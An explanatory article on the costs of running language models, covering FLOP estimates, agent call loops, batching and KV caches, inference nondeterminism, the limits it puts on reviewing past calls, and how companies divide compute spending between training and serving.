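# Running a deployed language model: what inference costs, and how that shapes monitoring

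## Training a language model and running it

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Companies have built products such as ChatGPT and Claude around these models. A developer first has to train the model, which is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the field led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The developer then runs the trained model each time someone uses it, which engineers call *inference*.

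### Weights, tokens and the forward pass

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, a number called its *weight*. In formulas, weights are usually called *parameters*. Llama 2 70B, an older model from Meta, has 70 billion weights in 80 layers. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, puts each layer at about 1.75 gigabytes, so the whole model takes up roughly 140 gigabytes.

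Before the model processes a text, software splits it into *tokens*, which are often words or parts of words. The model receives each token as an integer, its position in a fixed vocabulary. In a *forward pass*, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and multiplies these lists by matrices of weights, layer after layer. Most current models are transformers, which use an "attention" mechanism to combine information from each token with information from the tokens before it. The pass produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are the model's prediction of the next token.

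Software picks one token using those scores, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. An answer of 200 tokens therefore takes about 200 passes in a row, which is why chatbots can display an answer while the model is still producing it. A "reasoning" model works the same way but first writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, and each token of those steps also takes a pass.

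### From pre-training to operation

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data. In *pre-training* they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the predictions are wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a broad range of information but is not yet adapted to a particular use.

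*Post-training* adjusts the weights further. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task repeatedly, and the algorithm rewards the good attempts. The reward can be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They then evaluate it further to help decide whether to release it.

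For release, the developer combines the model with other software, such as a chat interface, web access and perhaps a filter for harmful content. Customers use the system through a website or a programming interface, or they download the weights if the developer publishes them. In *internal deployment*, a company uses a model for its own work, often before the public gets it. Once a model is in operation, the developer gathers feedback and makes updates. Some updates involve more fine-tuning, so the phases overlap, and one version may be in use while its successor is in training.

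The difference between training and inference is nevertheless exact, because only training changes the weights. When a user tells a chatbot something new, the model can use it for as long as it remains in the text of the conversation, but the weights do not change.

### The cost of a token in training and in use

Engineers count computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A *dense* model is one in which every token passes through all the weights. For such models *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave two estimates that are still standard:

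- training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token;
- inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token that the model processes.

The factor of 2 comes from the forward pass, in which each token takes part in one multiplication and one addition per parameter. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives this explanation in its appendix.

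Training adds a *backward pass*, which accounts for the other 4. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, which began at Google DeepMind, derives the figure from a single matrix of weights. If the matrix has P rows and M columns and the input is N tokens, the forward multiplication takes 2NPM FLOP. The training algorithm then compares the prediction with the text that really followed, expresses the error as a number (the loss) and works back through the layers from the last to the first. At each matrix, it calculates how the loss would change with each weight, which determines how to adjust the weight. It also calculates how the loss would change with the input to the matrix, which is used in the same calculations for the layer before. Each result takes a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one, 2NPM, so the total is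 6NPM. Inference stops after the first 2NPM, which explains the factor of three.

The estimate has found its way into regulation. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, offers the formula C ≈ 6 · P · D to companies that need to know whether a model exceeds a threshold in the EU's AI Act. Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. One of the worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

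6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

The same model needs about 7.6 billion FLOP to process one token at inference. These figures are rough, and the Commission allows companies a 30% margin of error.

The estimate of 2 FLOP per parameter for each token has to be adjusted for some designs. A *mixture-of-experts* model has many parallel blocks of weights in a layer, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so the estimate should count only the parameters used for that token. If a model has 100 billion parameters and uses 10 billion for each token, inference takes about 20 billion FLOP per token, compared with about 200 billion for a dense model of the same size. Looped models take more computation than their parameter count suggests, because they run one block of weights several times for each token. *Truncate or Not?* (2026), a study of such models, counts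 the block's computation again for each loop.

The estimate is also too low for long texts, because it leaves out the part of attention that compares each token with the earlier ones, and this part grows with the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of this computation to the rest as T/8D, where T is the length of the text in tokens and D is the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token. In a model with a width of about 8,000, the two are equal at around 64,000 tokens. Most chats are far shorter than that, but coding agents routinely exceed it.

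### One task, many calls

A *call* is one request to the model and the response it returns. A question to a chatbot may need only one call. An *agent*, a model with software that lets it use tools and continue until a task is finished, usually needs several. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the example of a user who asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project.

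The first call is much longer than the user's sentence because Codex precedes that sentence with general instructions, tool definitions, rules about which folders it may write to and a note of the current folder. The model responds with some reasoning and a request to run a command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the agent software runs it on the user's machine, adds the output to everything that came before and sends it all as a second call. The model may then request another command, such as an edit to the file, and the cycle repeats until it writes a closing message to the user. If the user then complains that the diagram lacks something, the next call contains the entire history and the complaint.

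The whole sequence of messages, reasoning, tool uses and results in one such task is a *trajectory*. A *conversation* is a single thread between a user and the system, and it can hold several tasks, such as the diagram, then the complaint, then perhaps an unrelated bug. An *account* is the customer identity under which calls reach the provider, and it can span any number of conversations over months or years. Authors use "turn" for different units. Bolin uses it for everything from the user's message to the closing answer, while *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), a paper on coding agents, uses it for a single call together with its tool results.

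Because each call repeats the earlier context, the total text sent grows faster than the number of calls. If the first prompt has 10,000 tokens and every later call adds 1,000, the tenth call sends 19,000 tokens and the ten calls together send 145,000. Codex could refer to the earlier responses instead of resending them. Bolin explains that OpenAI chose to resend everything mainly to keep each request self-contained, which suits customers who do not want the company to retain their data.

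Providers reduce the expense with prompt caching, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. It works only when a new prompt starts with exactly the same tokens as an old one. Caching makes the repeated context cheaper, but *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that it doesn't change the number of tokens in each call.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured daily use of coding agents in 4,265 sessions from 43 developers, who worked with Codex and with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between September 2025 and June 2026. One user request led on average to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool uses. A minority of long tasks raised these averages. Half of the requests involved no more than two tool uses, while the top one per cent involved 113 or more. The median call had about 119,000 tokens of earlier context, 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens.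 Across all sessions, there were nearly 300 input tokens for every output token. The developers recorded their own work, much of it research on computer systems, so agents used in other fields may show a different pattern.

Each model has a *context window*, the maximum number of tokens that one call can hold, input and output together, which limits how much earlier text a call can repeat. When a session nears the limit, the agent software can replace the earlier text with a much shorter version, a step known as compaction. The latest call then no longer contains the full trajectory, so anyone who wants to see all of it has to go back to earlier calls. Zhu and colleagues found compaction in just under 10% of sessions.

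### Inference inside training

Reinforcement learning runs the model in much the same way before deployment. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) divides each training step into three phases. First, in the rollout, the model generates responses to a batch of prompts. A checker or a second model then scores the responses. Finally, a backward pass updates the weights, and the next step starts with the updated model. On a programming problem, a single attempt can be a full trajectory. *Laminar* (2025), which presents a system for this kind of training, describes attempts in which the model interacts over several rounds with a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs.

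The rollout is ordinary inference. Generating a token takes an estimated 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes 6, so if each token is used for learning once, generation should be about a quarter of the computation. It takes a much larger share of the time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that rollouts took 84% of the time for a code model and 91% for a mathematics model when responses were limited to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% when the limit was 32,000 or higher. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, found 49% and 58% in its own smaller tests and cites other measurements from about 70% to over 90%.

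The share evidently depends on the set-up, but all of these figures are well above a quarter. Generation is slow because every token needs its own forward pass, and memory speed limits each pass more than arithmetic does. Chips also sit idle while waiting for the longest response in the batch to finish. FLOP counts are therefore a poor guide to how long a model occupies the hardware.

"Training compute" can include a good deal of inference. The European Commission tells companies to count the forward passes that generate non-public synthetic training data, even for samples they discard, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. Companies need not count computation for evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour), because its purpose is diagnosis and it does not make the model more capable.

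### Evaluation and oversight

Developers try to limit harm at several points in this sequence. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes a strategy that combines safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring.

*Pre-release evaluation* means the tests that a developer or an outside body runs on a model to help the developer decide whether to release it. The testers choose the inputs and examine what the model does with them.

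*Runtime oversight* means monitoring a model in use and having the power to block a response, pause the service or withdraw the model. A *monitor* is any system that reads the model's inputs, outputs, reasoning, actions or internal states and scores them for signs of trouble.

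## What one call costs

A provider serves many users from the same chips, so the cost of a call depends on how long it occupies a chip and on how many other calls share the chip during that time. Most of these chips are graphics processors (GPUs). Nvidia's H100, a common one, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and its arithmetic units must read numbers from that memory before they can work on them.

### From the queue to the last token

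A new request first waits in a queue. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how vLLM, an open-source program for running models, keeps one list of requests that have started and another of requests that are waiting. The group of requests that a chip processes together is called a *batch*. vLLM can add a waiting request to the batch and remove a finished one between any two forward passes. This is called *continuous batching*, and it means short requests don't have to wait for long ones to finish.

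The server then runs all the prompt's tokens through the model in parallel, a stage called *prefill*. The attention mechanism computes a "key" and a "value" for each token, two lists of numbers that later tokens need to draw information from it. The server stores these in the *KV cache*. Prefill also produces the first output token. If the prompt is very long, the server may split it into chunks and process them alongside other users' requests, which would otherwise have to pause.

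The remaining output comes from *decode*, which produces one token per forward pass. Each pass takes in only the newest token and reads the keys and values of the earlier ones from the cache. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every token. The server usually streams the answer token by token, so users notice both the wait for the first token and the pace of the tokens after it.

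When the answer is complete, the server can delete the KV cache to free memory or keep it for a while in case the next call begins with the same text. If memory runs short, the server evicts some caches, typically those unused for longest. If a follow-up call arrives after its cache has been evicted, the server has to run prefill from the beginning.

### Arithmetic and memory bandwidth

At 16-bit precision, an H100 can perform about 989 trillion FLOP per second and read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. It can therefore do about 295 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in two FLOP for each token, so a forward pass over N tokens performs about N FLOP for every byte of weights it reads. If N is below about 295, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time while weights are read from memory.

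A prompt of 2,000 tokens is well above that number, so arithmetic limits how fast the chip can process it. Decode for a single user has an N of 1, so the chip spends almost all its time reading weights. Providers address this by batching requests. If 100 users each need their next token, the chip can read the weights once and use them for all 100.

Erdil puts this into a simple model of a dense language model on one chip, with texts short enough that the KV cache hardly matters:

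- time per token = the larger of p·N/B and 2·N·b/C
- cost per token = time per token × price of the chip per second / b

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, C the chip's FLOP per second and b the batch size. Reading the weights takes time p·N/B, and the arithmetic takes time 2·N·b/C. The estimated time is the larger of the two because a chip can read and calculate at the same time.

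The best batch size is b = p·C/(2B), where the two times are equal. Below that size, the chip could serve another user without slowing anyone down. Above it, adding users makes everyone wait longer without lowering the cost per token, so it is better to send the extra requests to another chip.

A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each occupies 16 gigabytes. On an H100 that rents for two dollars an hour, reading the weights from memory takes about 4.8 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one token takes about 16 microseconds.

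| Batch size | Time per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 ms | 209 | $2.65 |
| 32 | 4.8 ms | 209 | 8.3 cents |
| 295 | 4.8 ms | 209 | 0.9 cents |
| 1,000 | 16.2 ms | 62 | 0.9 cents |

These figures are lower bounds for short contexts. They assume the chip always runs at its advertised peak and there are always enough requests to fill the batch.

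Measurements support the general pattern but show that the predicted performance levels are optimistic. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (Mittal, Gubrani and Kakollu, 2026) timed a small model's final layer, which computes the scores for the next token. On an A100, the H100's predecessor, the layer should in theory switch from memory-limited to arithmetic-limited operation at a batch of about 183, but the measured switch came somewhere between 256 and 512. With a batch of 1, the layer used 82–99% of the available memory bandwidth and less than 1% of the arithmetic capacity. The other layers were much less efficient. One pass took 0.667 milliseconds for a single request, about ten times the theoretical figure.

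### Why output tokens cost more than input tokens

On the same idealised H100, processing a 2,000-token prompt takes about 32 milliseconds of arithmetic. Generating a 500-token answer takes about 2.4 seconds, roughly 74 times as long, even though the answer has a quarter as many tokens.

Batching narrows the cost gap between input and output tokens. With 295 requests in the batch, each output token accounts for about 16 microseconds of chip time, the same as an input token. If every batch were that full, the provider would have little reason to charge different prices for the two. Batches are usually smaller because memory is limited and because users will pay for faster answers. Providers deliver faster answers by spreading a model over more chips, with fewer requests on each.

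Erdil estimates that decode for Llama 3 70B at a commercially sensible speed uses about 17% of the chip's arithmetic capacity, and assumes that prefill uses 50% or more. Input tokens should then cost about a third as much as output tokens, which matched OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o in August 2024. The match is only suggestive, because the 50% figure is an assumption.

Although input is cheaper than output, it can make up most of an agent's bill. Zhu and colleagues recorded nearly 300 input tokens for every output token. At that ratio, input would account for about 99% of the bill even at a third of the output price.

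### Long contexts

All the requests in a batch can share one read of the weights, but each request needs its own KV cache. For each token, Llama 3 8B stores 8 keys and 8 values in each of its 32 layers. Each key or value is 128 two-byte numbers, so the cache takes up 128 KiB per token, or about 13 gigabytes for a context of 100,000 tokens.

The weights leave at most 64 gigabytes free on an H100, enough for four such requests. Each pass then reads about 68 gigabytes, 16 for the weights and 52 for the caches, which takes about 20 milliseconds and produces four tokens. The cost is about $2.84 per million tokens, slightly more than for a short request running alone on the chip.

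Even fairly ordinary requests are too long to run in the ideal batch of 295. That batch fits in memory only if no request has more than about 1,650 tokens of context, and at that length reading the caches raises the cost from 0.9 cents to about 4.5 cents per million tokens.

These figures are higher for larger models. Erdil does the calculation for Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters and stores about 360 kilobytes of cache per token. At 100,000 tokens of context, generating one token means reading 36 gigabytes of cache. The weights take up 244 gigabytes, so in a batch of more than about seven such requests, more data is read from the caches than from the weights. Reading the caches costs $6.06 per million output tokens, whatever the batch size.

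Developers have changed the attention mechanism to shrink the cache. In grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, several parts of the mechanism share one set of keys and values. The Chinese company DeepSeek goes further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Some layers of its model merge the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one and read only some of the merged entries. Other layers merge many more tokens at a time and read all the merged entries. DeepSeek also stores most of the numbers at 8 bits. It estimates that, with a million tokens of context, the cache is about 2% of the size that a common form of grouped-query attention would need. Such a model can serve far more long requests per chip, so the figures for Llama 3 8B are not a good guide to every current system.

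### Three ways to lower the cost

*Prompt caching* reduces prefill work by reusing the KV cache from an earlier call. The server can reuse the cache only for the opening tokens that exactly match the earlier prompt, because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it. The median coding call that Zhu and colleagues measured had 119,000 tokens of earlier context and 875 new ones. Passing all of them through the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 1.9 seconds on the idealised H100, while passing only the new ones would take about 14 milliseconds. Neither figure includes the work of attention.

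Ordinary chats also benefit. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) replayed 600 requests from about 160 chatbot conversations and found that roughly 64% of the prompt tokens repeated the previous turn.

This saving requires storage. While the user reads the answer or a tool runs, the cache for 119,000 tokens would occupy about 16 gigabytes that another request could use. Providers can move it to cheaper storage, and DeepSeek keeps some caches on disk. Prompt caching doesn't reduce the work of decode, where each new token still requires reading the whole cache.

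*Speculative decoding* speeds up decode by using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. A small, fast model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. For each proposed token, the server compares the large model's probability, p, with the small model's, q. It always accepts the token if p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. The resulting text has exactly the same probability distribution as text generated by the large model alone.

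Erdil found acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 within the Llama family. At a rate of 0.8, with five proposals at a time, each pass of the large model yields about 3.4 tokens on average. For Llama 3.1 405B, the estimated speed rises from 35 to 71 tokens per second, while the cost per million tokens rises from $6.54 to $7.33. The gain depends on spare arithmetic capacity, because if the batch already keeps the arithmetic units busy, every rejected token is wasted work.

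Some providers also run *prefill and decode on separate chips*. When the two share a chip, a new prompt of 2,000 tokens can delay everyone else's answers by 32 milliseconds, long enough for almost seven decode passes. Chunking spreads the delay out but does not remove the extra work from the chip. With separate groups of chips, the provider can choose a suitable batch size and type of chip for each stage. The total FLOP count stays the same, and the saving comes from using the hardware more fully.

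With separate groups, the server has to send the KV cache from one to the other. For 2,000 tokens of Llama 3 8B, the cache is about 260 megabytes, which takes about 5 milliseconds to send over a 50-gigabyte-per-second link. For 100,000 tokens, the transfer takes about a quarter of a second. The provider must also guess how large to make each group, since a shift from long prompts to long answers would leave one group idle and the other overloaded.

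### How the model compares with real providers

Commercial services often run faster than the 209 tokens per second that a single H100 allows. In 2024 the tracking service Artificial Analysis recorded Fireworks serving Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second for 20 cents per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for 90 cents per million. To reach such speeds, a provider has to split the model across several chips, which must exchange results several times in every layer.

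Erdil therefore extends the model in steps. One version adds only the delay of these exchanges. Fireworks' speeds were within a factor of two of the maximum predicted by this version, and its prices were less than twice the estimated cost of renting the chips. In this setting, the delay matters more than memory bandwidth, at least for short contexts, since doubling the bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about 20% or less.

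The full model also covers the KV cache, mixture-of-experts designs and the limited capacity of the network. It assumes that chips sustain 70% of their peak arithmetic and 75% of their peak bandwidth. Even with the weights compressed to 8 bits, it could not account for the best combination of speed and price on offer for Llama 3 70B until Erdil added speculative decoding. Erdil concludes that the provider probably used this or a similar technique, but notes that it may have had faster software for communication between chips.

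To predict which speed providers will choose, Erdil also needs a number for how much customers value faster tokens, and picks it to fit the observed data. With that number, Erdil's cost model gives optimal batch sizes of 58 to 247 requests for five large language models. The claim that nothing in the cost model was adjusted by hand is fair for the cost curves but not for the choice of this number. The cost model seems to predict the costs of openly available models on rented H100s to within about a factor of two. Outsiders cannot test it the same way on closed models, because their size and design are mostly secret.

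### What remains after the call

A provider that investigates a call later may have little more than the text. The model's layers produce internal states for every token, and the chip overwrites them within moments. Storing one state per layer for Llama 3 8B would take 256 KiB per token, or about 260 gigabytes for a million tokens, compared with roughly 4 megabytes for the text. A monitor that reads internal states therefore normally has to do so during the call. The KV cache lasts longer, but only until the server evicts it. The scores of the tokens the model did not choose are also lost unless the provider records them.

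An alternative is to run the same prompt again, but the answer may differ because most services pick tokens partly at random. It can change even at "temperature 0", a setting in which the software always picks the token with the highest score.

The same prompt can produce different text in batches of different sizes because of how computers round numbers. A floating-point number has a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. GPU software splits long sums into parts that it can process in parallel, and how it splits them depends on the batch size. It may add four numbers one after another in one batch and as two pairs in another. When two tokens have almost the same score, the tiny difference that results can change which one is picked, and every later token is then generated from different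 text.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traced the problem to batch size, which varies with the number of other users. Many engineers had blamed parallel processes that finish in an unpredictable order. The company's researchers pointed out that a typical forward pass contains no step that depends on this order, and that the same batch gives the same result every time. They asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

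Later studies found the same effect under more realistic loads. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again at six per second. The two versions of an answer often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they had almost nothing in common. The substance can change as well as the wording. Xin and colleagues tested a model on 1,319 school mathematics problems and found that a change in load alone altered its answer to 33 of them. If an investigator resends a prompt and the harmful response does not reappear, that is only weak evidence that the model never gave it.

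Providers can prevent the variation by fixing the order of the additions for all batch sizes, but this makes the software slower:

- In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvements.
- Gond and colleagues added one request that needed a repeatable answer to ten that did not. Because all eleven had to use the slower method, output fell by 56%.
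- Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%.

The newer papers offer methods that add less computation, and compare them with the older ones. Gond and colleagues generate tokens normally, then check them in groups of fixed size and redo any that differ, so most of the extra computation falls on the requests that need it. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately and pad every decode batch to the same size. Xin and colleagues fix only the few settings that depend on the batch, and report times per token of 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. They tested two models on four H100s, so it is too early to say that the slowdown has gone, but it no longer looks prohibitive.

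A provider could also leave the software as it is and record the conditions of each call. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced results exactly with standard software, given the chip type, the software versions, the number format, the division of the model among chips and the batch size. The text of the other requests in the batch made no difference. Some compressed models were an exception because their software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Most of the conditions rarely change, and the batch size is one whole number per forward pass. On a busy service the log might need more detail, since Xin and colleagues found that results can depend on how the server splits a request between prefill and decode and on how much of the prompt comes from a cache.

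*DiFR* (2025) presents a statistical method for checking whether a provider ran a model correctly. One version reruns the model with the same random seed and compares the output tokens. It reliably detects incorrect settings from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, which usually means combining many answers. Another version compares internal states and can detect small deviations using as little as one token.

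For a single past call, a simpler option is to feed the recorded prompt and answer back into the model as one long prompt. Because the tokens are fixed, rounding differences cannot change the text. The internal states will be close to the originals, though perhaps not identical. Cankaya measured differences of 1–5% after major updates to the software libraries. The computation is ordinary prefill, which takes about 40 milliseconds for 2,500 tokens in the 8-billion-parameter example. This method requires the complete text and the exact version of the weights that produced the answer.

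## How operating costs add up against training costs

A developer pays to train a model once but pays for inference every time someone uses it. Inference costs therefore keep growing while the model is in service, and with enough use they exceed the cost of training.

### When serving catches up with training

The FLOP estimates for training and inference give a simple break-even point for a dense model. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the number of tokens the model has processed for users:

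- training = 6 · N · D
- serving = 2 · N · T

Serving a model has used as much compute as training it when T = 3D, where T is the number of tokens served and D is the number of training tokens. Model size cancels out, so small and large models trained on the same number of tokens reach this point after serving the same number. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches it after serving 45 trillion. T includes both input and output tokens, but not tokens read from a prompt cache.

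Developers pay for chip time, though, and a chip usually does less useful arithmetic per hour when serving users than when training a model. Suppose training uses 40% of a chip's peak arithmetic capacity and serving uses 10%. Each FLOP then costs four times as much in serving, and the total serving cost matches the training cost after 45/4, or about 11, trillion tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters, on H100s at two dollars an hour, the training run would cost about $8.8 million. Serving would cost about 79 cents per million tokens, which adds up to the same amount after about 11 trillion tokens.

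The break-even point depends on the mix of input and output tokens. With Erdil's figures of about 17% for decode and 50% for prefill, it would be about 19 trillion tokens if they were all output and 56 trillion if they were all input. A service that mostly processes long documents therefore has to handle more tokens to break even than one that mostly generates text.

The number of users matters much more. If 100 million people each use 10,000 tokens a day, the model processes a trillion tokens a day and reaches 11 trillion in about 11 days. If a company runs the same model only for its 10,000 employees, at the same rate per person, reaching 11 trillion takes about 300 years.

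Mittal and colleagues express the same trade-off as training cost plus λ times inference cost, where λ is the amount of text served divided by the amount of training text. On the FLOP estimate, inference compute equals training compute at λ = 3. They describe a λ of 1,000 as typical of a production service and a million as typical of a busy public chatbot. These labels can't be right for models with very large training sets. With 15 trillion training tokens, a λ of one million would mean serving 15 quintillion tokens, or nearly two billion for every person alive.

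### Designing a model for heavy use

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind worked out how to divide a fixed training budget between parameters and training tokens. Their "Chinchilla" scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's quality from these two numbers, put the best ratio at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The laws leave out the cost of running the model, so a developer who expects many users can spend less overall by training a smaller model on more text.

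Suppose a model with 35 billion parameters can match one with 70 billion if it trains on 4.2 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training the smaller model takes about 8.8 × 10²³ FLOP, 50% more than the larger model's 5.9 × 10²³. But the smaller model uses 70 billion fewer FLOP for every token it serves, so it makes up for the extra training compute after serving 4.2 trillion tokens.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added inference to the scaling laws and concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer. They trained 47 models to test this. Quality was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, but formulas fitted only to models with ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimated how much the extra text would help. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) likewise found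 that fitting a reliable formula requires data from models trained well past the Chinchilla ratio. Its formula had a prediction error below 0.72%, compared with 11.8–13.4% for the Chinchilla version.

The more developers cut inference compute, the more extra training compute each further cut takes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting inference compute to a tenth takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Even if it takes only 10 times as much, a cut that large reduces total compute only if the developer would otherwise use more than ten times as much compute for inference as for training. Smaller cuts reduce the total at lower ratios of inference to training compute.

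Expected use can affect the choice of vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary splits text into fewer tokens and so needs fewer forward passes, but it slows the final layer. In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, training was cheapest with a vocabulary of about 16,000 tokens. For a service with batches of 256 requests, the cheapest size for training and serving combined was 65,000 if the model would serve as much text as it had trained on, and 262,000 if it would serve a hundred times as much. Quality varied by less than 2%. They measured these costs on small models, where the final layer accounts for an unusually large share of the computation, so the effect is probably weaker in large ones.

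Developers can also use *distillation*, in which a large model writes answers and a smaller one learns to imitate them. The smaller model benefits from the large model's training and is much cheaper to run.

A provider can also route easy requests to a smaller, cheaper model. If that model costs a tenth as much per request and can handle 70% of all requests, the average cost per request falls to 37% of what it was. The provider loses some of this saving when it has to rerun a misrouted request on the larger model.

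Providers pass some of these costs on to customers through their prices. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Providers commonly set separate prices for new input, cached input and output, since each takes a different amount of chip time. If output costs three times as much as new input, and cached input costs a tenth as much, caching cuts the price of the median coding-agent call that Zhu and colleagues measured to about a ninth. Cached tokens still make up almost 90% of that reduced price.

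### How companies divide their spending

The break-even calculation covers a single training run, but companies also pay for experiments, failed attempts, synthetic data and work on the next model, and these cost far more than the final run. The research organisation Epoch AI used press reports to break down OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 into $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research figure spread over several years.

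Epoch AI separately estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on compute for research and development (R&D), of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. So OpenAI spent more than three times as much on inference as on final training runs, but well under half of what it spent on R&D overall. This is why Erdil can describe inference costs as comparable to or higher than initial training costs, even though company accounts show R&D as the larger expense.

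*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives newer figures from leaked audited statements, which Zitron says the Financial Times verified. OpenAI's cost of revenue, the expense of providing what it sells, rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025, and its R&D spending rose from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion. Both can include costs other than compute. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, thinks inference probably explains the increase in cost of revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing, are a closer guide to its compute spending. They came to $17.2 billion in 2025, of which OpenAI booked $10.59 billion as R&D and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue.

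Anthropic published its own figures in October 2026, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used them to estimate how the company divides its compute. Half-year figures in such filings are normally unaudited.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving customers | Serving as a share of the total | Basis |
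|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.0bn | $1.8bn | 31% | Press reports, compiled by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft only | $10.59bn | $6.05bn | 35% | Leaked audited accounts, from Zitron |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.20bn | $1.02bn | at most 44% | Prospectus and estimates by Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93bn | $2.38bn | at most 27% | Prospectus and estimates by Tom's Hardware |

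Anthropic's serving figures leave out the cost of free access to Claude, which Tom's Hardware puts at no more than $640 million in the first half of 2026. Adding that amount would raise the serving share to about 34%.

Inference in the technical sense probably takes a still higher share of compute, because the R&D figures include reinforcement learning rollouts and synthetic data generation. At Anthropic, they also include the company's own use of Claude. Nobody outside these companies can say how much higher the share is.

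Serving's share of costs can fall even when demand is strong. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the two half-years, while the cost of serving customers rose 2.3-fold. The company says customers want more compute than it has available, so a shortage of chips, as well as any gains in efficiency, may have held down serving costs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half.

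### Is inference getting cheaper?

People who disagree about this are often talking about different prices. The *price per token* is the rate on a provider's price list. The *price of a fixed capability* is the lowest cost of reaching a given test score with any model. The *price per completed task* is what a customer pays for the work they want done now.

The price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares current and past prices for running benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Cheaper hardware and competition between providers explain some of the fall. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the paper looks only at openly available models and divides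 out the fall in hardware prices, which leaves a factor of about 3 per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives this figure as 3.22 for a test of difficult science questions, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

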